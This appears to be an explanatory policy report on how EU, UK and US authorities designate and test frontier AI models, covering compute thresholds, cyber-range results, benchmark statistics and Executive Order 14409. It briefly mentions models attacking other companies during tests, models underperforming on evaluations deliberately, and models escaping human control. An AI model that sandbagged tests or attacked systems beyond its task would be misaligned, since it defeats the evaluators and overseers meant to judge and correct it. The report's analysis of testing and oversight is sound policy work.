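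The Commission did not initially name the recipients of its requests, but cash.ch later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted to unintended attacks by their models on other companies during tests. The requests do not establish a breach. On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Three days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the first test of enforcement to these incidents.

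The Commission has been blunter in public. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was high time for the developers "to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. No recall or fine under these powers is publicly known.

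The Commission also wants to depend less on what developers tell it. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. MLex reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that draft procedural rules would let it inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure as well as source code. Access to the weights and infrastructure is important because source code alone reveals little about what a trained model can do.

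Etailment added that the Commission would not discuss particular model versions or say whether they were available in the EU. The safety and security duties in question apply only to models with systemic risk, so the Commission is presumably treating some of the recipients' models as having systemic risk. With the list missing as well, outsiders cannot tell which models those are, or whether they include the ones that caused the incidents.

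### Whether the threshold will change

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends technical parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires it to update the threshold and supplement it with benchmarks when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The official text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25, after the EU had amended other parts of the Act. No proposal to revise it has come to light, but there are signs of preparation. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* describes six reports by the Joint Research Centre with significant implications for how the EU regulates general-purpose models.

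Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which no longer match the most advanced ones. The Commission would also have to find and designate more of the efficient models one by one. Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 would include R1, along with many models that give no reason for concern.

Benchmarks would help with both problems, because a small model with a high score could enter the category automatically and a large one with a low score would have better grounds to leave it. But a developer that wanted to stay out could train its model to do badly on a published test, and another model's score could rise because test questions accidentally ended up in its training data. So the Commission would have to replace the tests often, and keeping the new questions secret would make its decisions harder for outsiders to predict.

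### Is the category too broad?

The Commission justifies the list on the grounds that the most advanced models create risks on a larger scale than ordinary software. When enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these models "create risks on an entirely new scale" (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). A Commission question-and-answer document defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The category is deliberately broad. Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. A law that required proof of a particular danger would therefore often apply too late.

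Virkkunen also said that the Act gives innovators legal certainty. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that companies have disputed this, arguing that the Act's technical distinctions, including the classification of systemic risk, are hard to interpret in practice. Both sides are partly right, because a developer can easily tell whether it has used more than 10^25 operations, but not whether a smaller model matches the most advanced ones or how the Commission would weigh seven criteria that have no stated weights.

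A more serious objection is that the category does not identify the danger. The risks it covers, as listed by The Brussels Times, range from hacking and weapons of mass destruction to manipulation, damage to fundamental rights and models that escape human control. A hospital's security manager who learned that a model was in the category would not know whether to repair her network, and a public health agency would not know whether to prepare for a model that could help people misuse pathogens. The American designation of June 2026 is at least specific, since it concerns hacking. The European category also has only one level, so a model trained with just over 10^25 operations that cannot write a working exploit has the same status as GPT-6 Astra would have.

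The single level is defensible as long as its main consequence is that developers must investigate and manage their own models' risks. Those duties can vary with what a developer finds, so a harmless model should need less mitigation. But the single level would be a poor basis for withdrawing a model, because neither training compute nor 10,000 business users shows that a model is too dangerous to sell. To justify a withdrawal, the Commission would need evidence about the particular model, which it could get by using its testing powers.

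The Commission could use developers' own warnings instead, but if a frank warning led directly to a ban, developers would have a strong reason to write milder ones. Virkkunen suggested that talk of extreme danger might be partly marketing, but added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, cash.ch reported. That reaction is understandable when a company releases a model at its own highest danger level, but the Act depends on developers to notify the Commission, assess their models honestly and report incidents.

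## Government laboratories that test models: the UK and US institutes

The European Commission is still building facilities to test models itself, but the UK and US governments already have laboratories that do so. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has received models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Unlike a compute threshold, their tests record what a particular model did when told to break into a network.

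Neither institute's finding is a legal designation. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers is legally required to listen to CAISI.

### From access to a written finding

Testers first need access to the model. If the developer has published the weights, testers can download them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for safeguards. With a closed model, testers depend on the developer's cooperation.

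The institutes usually also need a special version of the model. The public version of a closed model refuses many dangerous requests, so its score would partly measure those refusals rather than what the model can do. Developers therefore often supply copies with reduced safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with three American models, it used versions without their usual external filters. These versions kept the refusals trained into the models, so even these scores may be slightly low.

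CAISI tested safeguards separately, on the versions that ordinary customers use. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved writing a working exploit with no stated criminal purpose.

The tests vary in realism. The simplest are sets of questions. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a flaw in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", which proves that it got in. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI uses narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty to test specific skills, and ranges to test whether a model can sustain a long attack without help.

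Small choices about the set-up can change a score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse in mathematics without a prompt Z.ai had written for the purpose. To check that it was running the model properly, CAISI first reproduced some of the scores Z.ai had published. Testers also have to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can process in one attempt. A model with a larger budget can try more approaches before it stops.

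A model's output is partly random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore repeat the tasks and report a success rate with a margin of error. The margin covers chance but not differences in set-up. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) scored it at 24 per cent in a joint assessment. Chance could explain the gap, but so could a small change in how the testers ran the model.

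An institute then has to turn the scores into a written judgement. CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2 lists CAISI's results beside the developer's claims and describes each test and how the models were configured. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI did not say in the report whether this made the model too dangerous to publish, and it had no legal standard for deciding.

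### Why governments run their own tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) reported that on its own tests, some of them unpublished, the model performed like an American one released eight months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

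To combine results from many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, a is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty and e is about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, p is one half. CAISI estimates a and d by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

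DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where the DeepSeek model has an even chance. The score is a convenient summary of general ability but a poor basis for designation, because CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model could therefore be excellent at hacking and still get a modest total. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also calculated a separate hacking score, which is more useful to an official worried about attacks on hospitals.

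NIST, CAISI's parent institute, describes it as a key element in efforts to advance American leadership in AI, so CAISI is not an entirely neutral judge of Chinese models. Publishing the method and choosing the tests in advance reduce the room for bias.

### The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company

By the spring of 2026, UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks could hardly separate the best models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it solved expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model had solved any of these tasks before April 2025. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in its main set, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours. The institute allowed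 only 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit it considers low.

UK AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend. The human times are rough, because the institute timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Even so, a law that named a passing score on a fixed set of tasks would probably be out of date within a year.

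The institute's ranges are harder. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it, and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

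Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Because the newer version had the same name, a designation limited to the April version would not have applied to it. A designation of any model named Mythos Preview would have applied, but would have been based partly on tests of the older version.

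Other models soon gained the same ability. In July UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish with open weights, and it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. By then four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 was still clearly weaker than the strongest American models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. On ExploitBench it never managed to run its own code on the target, which they did on about half of the tasks.

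### What a range without defenders can show

The Last Ones has no security staff watching the network and no software to detect an intruder, and it does not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. In a well-run company, somebody might notice the attack at the fifth step and cut the intruder off, so a success rate of 6 in 10 does not mean the model has a 60% chance of taking over such a company. The designers also built a complete route through the network, which a real network may not have. The model starts inside the network, so the test does not measure whether it could break in.

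AISI rightly concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once it had access to them. It could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. The finding is still serious because many real organisations have weak defences. In the invented case of Calder's model Marlin, where the legislature wanted to protect hospitals and power companies, the test range would represent a small clinic with old software reasonably well, but a national grid operator poorly. AISI is now building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

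The test can also understate what a model can do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could spend more on computing could expect better results. A model may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. UK AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way there. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Models may also underperform in tests, deliberately or otherwise.

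### What a threshold would do with ten attempts

Suppose a law required officials to designate any model that completed a range in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The April version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded 3 times, would not have been designated, but the newer version, which succeeded 6 times, would have been. Ten attempts are a small sample, however. If the two versions had been equally good and nine of their 20 attempts had succeeded, the newer version would have had at least six of those successes about 18 per cent of the time by chance. UK AISI had other evidence of improvement, including the results on Cooling Tower, but it would not have counted under the rule.

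The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k successes in n attempts for a model whose true success rate is p:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k successes can fall among n attempts. The formula assumes that the true rate stays the same and that one attempt does not affect another. There are 252 ways to get 5 successes in 10 attempts, and for a model with a true rate of 30 per cent, their combined probability is about 10 per cent. Adding the probabilities of 6 to 10 successes brings the chance of designation to 15 per cent. For a model with a true rate of 50 per cent, the chance is 62 per cent, so the rule would miss it more than a third of the time.

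More attempts help, but no number of them can reliably settle the case of a model whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold. If testers ran the range 40 times and required 20 successes, the model with a true rate of 30 per cent would almost never qualify, while the one with a true rate of 50 per cent would qualify only 56 per cent of the time.

A better rule would state what officials must establish and how confident they must be. Suppose the law requires 95 per cent confidence that a model's true success rate is above 30 per cent. The passing score must then be high enough that a model with a true rate of exactly 30 per cent would reach it no more than 5 per cent of the time. The passing score would be at least 6 successes in 10 attempts, or at least 18 in 40. The table gives the chance of designation under each rule.

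| Rule | True rate 30% | True rate 50% | True rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more in 10 | 15% | 62% | 83% |
| 20 or more in 40 | 0.6% | 56% | 93% |
| 6 or more in 10 (95% confidence) | 5% | 38% | 63% |
| 18 or more in 40 (95% confidence) | 3% | 79% | 98% |

With ten attempts, the confidence requirement protects developers at the expense of possible victims, because the rule misses a model with a true rate of 50 per cent more often than it flags it. With forty attempts at the same confidence level, the rule flags that model 79 per cent of the time but requires four times as much computation.

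The law could also put the burden of proof on the developer, and designate every model unless testers were 95 per cent confident that its true success rate was below 30 per cent. With ten attempts, only a model that failed every time would avoid designation, so Kimi K3, which succeeded once, would be designated. Whether the same ten results lead to designation can therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof, and testers cannot make that political choice for the legislature.

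Even a thousand attempts on The Last Ones would measure a model's success only on that range. Testers need more ranges to learn how it performs on networks in general, but experts take time to build them. UK AISI had two in May 2026.

### DualChem and the difficulty of testing chemistry

Testers can safely let a model complete an attack on a simulated network, but they cannot let somebody make a chemical weapon to find out whether the model's instructions work, so for chemistry they mostly ask the model questions. DualChem, a test that the American company Scale AI built with CAISI, has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, while DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm.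 One of Scale's researchers gave the example of how to synthesise a protein.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, they generally answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models often rated a question's danger differently from the experts. They usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

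With 600 questions, chance affects the result much less than in ten attempts at a range, and the margin of error on a score of 67 per cent is about 4 points either way. But Scale wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, and the score measures only how much the model knows. To measure that help, researchers would have to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a textbook and a search engine. A model could also get two-thirds of the questions right and still fail at the one step on which a weapon depends. DualChem is therefore better suited to choosing which models deserve a closer look than to designating them.

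Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. The company also builds testing systems for private customers, so it has an interest in how the industry receives its tests. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

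### CAISI's agreements and publications

CAISI tests closed models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had these agreements since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed them in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the developers never released. The Next Web pointed out that companies can withdraw at any time and that CAISI can neither demand a model nor delay its release. A company could legally release a model it suspected was dangerous without letting CAISI test it. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website later in May, without explanation.

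CAISI's published findings have mostly been about Chinese models, as President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directed. It assessed several DeepSeek models in September 2025, and in November it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release. Reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in 2026. These reports also include a little information about American models, which CAISI tests for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report, for instance, lists ExploitBench scores of 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 40.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, but it includes no judgement on whether Mythos Preview is dangerous.

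On 9 June 2026, a week after the order that created the classified US designation, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the Journal's story relied on unnamed sources. Senator Budd's office protested on 26 June, saying that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. Budd wanted CAISI to publish "to the extent possible" and to work with the National Security Agency, one of three bodies the order required to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

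The pause was not complete, at least at first. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but quotes a stock-market value from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished or revised it later. The institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Both models are Chinese, which would fit a pause that applied mainly to American models, but there is no public text of the instruction to confirm this.

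Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models seem to have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department on 13 August about press reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. The Action Plan had told CAISI to study both and to publish "as appropriate". By 8 November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Scale's release of DualChem is a partial exception, though Scale published the results rather than CAISI.

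### Money, leadership and the White House

CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer put its total for 2026 nearer $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The Next Web reported that CAISI has fewer than 200 staff, but the number must be much lower, since $15 million would pay 200 people only $75,000 each and leave nothing for computing.

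UK AISI also seems to find more vulnerabilities than CAISI. Transformer found that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is only suggestive, because CAISI may have reported problems privately and the developers chose what to publish.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Press reports attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

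Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials had by then asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

There is a good case for closer ties. A testing body is of little use if decision-makers ignore it, and Transformer's account suggests that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the restrictions placed on Anthropic's models in June. Supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It might also get test results to senior officials sooner, which would matter if a developer planned to release a dangerous model within days.

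Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. It could also exaggerate a danger to punish a company it dislikes, which is a reasonable worry after the removal of Burns. The critics did not cite any finding that officials had altered. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected more broadly that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

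UK AISI's experience suggests that closeness to the government doesn't have to stop a testing body from publishing its findings. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. It has still published detailed results on American companies' most powerful models, including the failures and the limits of its own tests. If the White House altered one of CAISI's findings, outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because they would have no published version to compare with what officials said.

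## The classified US designation under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the category "covered frontier model" for AI models that pass a classified threshold of hacking ability. It gave the central role to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's most sensitive networks. Developers take part voluntarily, under a framework that officials finished at the end of July. As of early December 2026, the government was not known to have published the framework or the threshold, or to have named any model in the category.

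### From Mythos Preview to a 30-day window

The order grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. The announcement alarmed people in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The situation was awkward for the government, which had no process of its own. A private company had identified the danger, chosen which organisations could use the model to check their own systems, and decided how long everyone else would wait. Another developer might have released a similar model without warning anybody.

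Officials first discussed a narrower plan, in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, was considering this plan and had met technology companies and trade groups the week before. The tests would have protected governments as customers but done little for a hospital attacked with a model that no government had bought.

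The plan that replaced it covered models before release, and at one stage gave the government 90 days to examine them. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* records that the final order allows up to 30 days. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis, notes that press reports described the length as a major sticking point and the cut as critical to winning over sceptical companies. O'Brien reported in *Trump signs executive order* that less than two weeks earlier Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

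The shorter period gives defenders less time to fix flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a supplier 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Officials could use a new model to find many flaws in 30 days, but suppliers would probably not have fixed them all by then.

### What Section 3 asks of officials and developers

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a testing process and a framework for cooperation with developers. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, only had to be consulted.

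The testing process is a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches a set threshold becomes a covered frontier model. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* observes that this could signal a move away from the compute thresholds the federal government had relied on. A small, efficiently trained model could in principle qualify if it were good enough at hacking.

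The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, other defence officials. It is not entirely clear whether the Director only sets the threshold or also decides which models meet it. In the Federal Register text, "such a determination" follows a phrase about determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the Director does only the first. A later clause lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model meets the designation, but it does not name the official who answers. Just Security reads the order as giving the NSA both tasks. That reading is more practical, since somebody has to apply the threshold, but a developer that disputed a designation would have reason to ask who made it.

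There is a good case for choosing the NSA, whose staff find and exploit software flaws professionally and know about attacks that CAISI's testers may never have seen. But the NSA also has an interest in using strong hacking models itself. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency with a month's early access to a model could use it to repair American software or to collect flaws for its own operations. Section 3 provides for limits on how the government uses a model, but leaves them to the framework, which is secret.

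The framework lets a developer ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to a model that does, and help the government choose trusted partners, the organisations that get the model before its general release. The developer can give the government access up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many press reports described this step as a review of up to 30 days before public release, which comes later.

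Suppose the invented company Calder wants to release its hacking model, Marlin, to hospitals on 1 July and to everyone else on 1 August. The government's access could start on 1 June, one month before the hospitals' and two months before the public's. Because 30 days is a maximum, Calder could also offer the government access only a week before the hospitals. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can be the only ones with the model, and Just Security points out that this period could last indefinitely.

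The access clause applies only to models already covered, but the NSA can hardly judge an unreleased model without testing it. The agency must therefore get access before a model is covered, and the order sets no time limit on that earlier access.

Designation can bring benefits as well as burdens. The order also tells the civilian cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The agency's guidance on this was due within 30 days, a month before the deadline for deciding which models were covered.

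### What the order leaves out

The order covers some of the seven parts of a designation mechanism and leaves others to the framework or to the officials concerned.

| Part | What the order provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Innovation and security, chiefly cyber defence | Which attacks or victims matter most |
| Trigger | A developer may ask whether its model qualifies | Whether the NSA may examine a model that nobody has submitted |
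| Evidence | A classified benchmark | A standard of evidence, or any right to submit other tests |
| Threshold | An instruction to set one | A definition of a covered frontier model |
| Decider | The NSA Director, after consultation | What happens if the consulted officials disagree |
| Consequence | Up to 30 days' government access, then access for trusted partners | Criteria for choosing partners, and a date for general release |
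| Review or removal | Nothing | Written reasons, appeal, expiry and removal |

It also requires no public reporting, not even a yearly count of the models that officials have designated.

The lack of written reasons could make the other omissions worse. Marlin's designation depended on whether the testers could use a free scanning program. Under the American order, officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so Calder might learn only that Marlin had passed the threshold. It could not object to the scanner without knowing that the testers had used one. The order would also allow officials to give one developer a full report and its rival a one-line answer.

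Before the order, officials were also worried that advanced models could assist with biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo. But the benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that gave expert help with pathogens but was poor at hacking would not be designated.

In a note of 9 July, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also pointed out that the order relies on existing funding and does not settle which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. It warned that models could go unexamined if major developers decline to take part, since the scheme is voluntary, and that officials might draw the criteria too narrowly or have too little time to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could create an attractive target for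 hackers.

### Why the order could not compel developers

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that refuses a review, or releases its model on the tenth day of one, therefore breaks no rule in the order. But the clause does not stop officials from restricting a model under another law, and Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers.

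The other clause, Section 5(c), provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Most executive orders contain similar wording. As a result, Calder could not sue the NSA for breaking the order if the NSA misread its own benchmark, and a hospital left off the list of trusted partners could not sue under the order either. Either might try the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. But courts usually require a final decision with legal consequences, and the government could argue that a designation under a voluntary scheme has none.

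The administration could not have made the scheme compulsory just by changing the order's wording. A president can instruct federal agencies, but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had neither when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Biden's 2023 order could require reports on large models because it relied on the Defense Production Act. Trump's order cites no particular statute, and Just Security concludes that the courts would have quickly blocked a compulsory permit system on this basis.

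The administration gives a different reason for the voluntary design. The order's opening section commits the government to work with the private sector and not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Both explanations could be true. If policy was the only obstacle, Trump could make reviews compulsory whenever he changed his mind, but if there was also a legal obstacle, he would first have to find a suitable statute or persuade Congress to pass one.

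Critics reply that companies cannot safely refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers against two Anthropic models, and later in June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the Commerce Department's action an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the scheme as de facto licensing. Mondaq's law-firm note says more cautiously that participation may be close to mandatory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

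These events are good evidence of pressure, but not of a penalty for staying out. Commerce acted against Anthropic seven weeks before the framework was finished, so it cannot have been punishing the company for declining to join. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review, and nobody outside the government can say what would happen to one that did. Informal pressure can still be worse for a company than a licence, because a licensing law normally gives the applicant a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal, and this order gives none of them.

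Large developers may also benefit. The order directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Just Security argues that the leading companies could use this role to entrench their position, since they would help decide who gets early access to the best models. The article cites a law firm, A&O Shearman, which noted that the order has no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen. This advice suggests that the choice may depend a good deal on relationships.

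### A finished framework that the White House would not publish

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. The official would not describe its contents or say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official's statement did not mention whether the NSA had also finished its benchmark.

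White House staff went through the document with selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said that the administration did not plan to release the document and that only participating companies would learn the details. Companies without an invitation could not find out how to take part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry and the public did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

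Parts of the framework leaked within days. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, several people briefed on the meetings said the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

If this account is right, the framework does not match the order. Section 3 bases the designation on hacking ability alone, without distinguishing open models from closed ones. The leaked definition is narrower because it leaves out open-weight models and any closed model that is no longer among the best. A model that matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability a year later might therefore escape review, even though it could attack the same networks. The definition is also broader because it covers national security risks, which need not involve hacking. The classified threshold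 may be more precise, but only officials and the developers they choose to tell would know.

The exclusion of open-weight models is the best-supported of the leaks. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also reported that such models were exempt and that officials had told companies they were considering an extension. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework provides that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.

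The exclusion has practical reasons. The scheme depends on developers who want the US government's goodwill, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. A month's preview is also useless once a model's weights are public. But these reasons do not explain why an American company should be exempt before it publishes a model's weights, when a review could still help and the release cannot be undone.

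By September, people in the industry still seemed unsure how the scheme worked. In an Axios article of 9 September, also headed *Scoop* (2026), sources said they did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or which models were covered. One said the definition amounted to officials telling companies "you know what I mean". Unlike the EU's AI Act, the framework also set no public standard for reporting incidents. A White House official replied that officials were still working with the industry on implementation.

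### The administration's reasons for secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must remain secret because tests related to national security can contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. This is a strong argument for hiding the test material, since the NSA would reveal an unrepaired flaw to attackers if it published a task based on it. There is also a case for hiding the exact threshold, because a company could tune a model to score just below it.

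These arguments do not apply to the whole framework. Explaining how to request a review, how long it takes and who makes the decision would not help anyone attack a network. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework was not classified. A White House official seemed to accept this in August, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone. The official is right that the order does not require publication, but that is not a reason to withhold the document.

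### The senators' questions and the records suit

On 3 August, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly sent the administration nine questions in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked about the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked how a company could submit technical evidence, get a decision by a deadline and appeal. No reply is publicly known.

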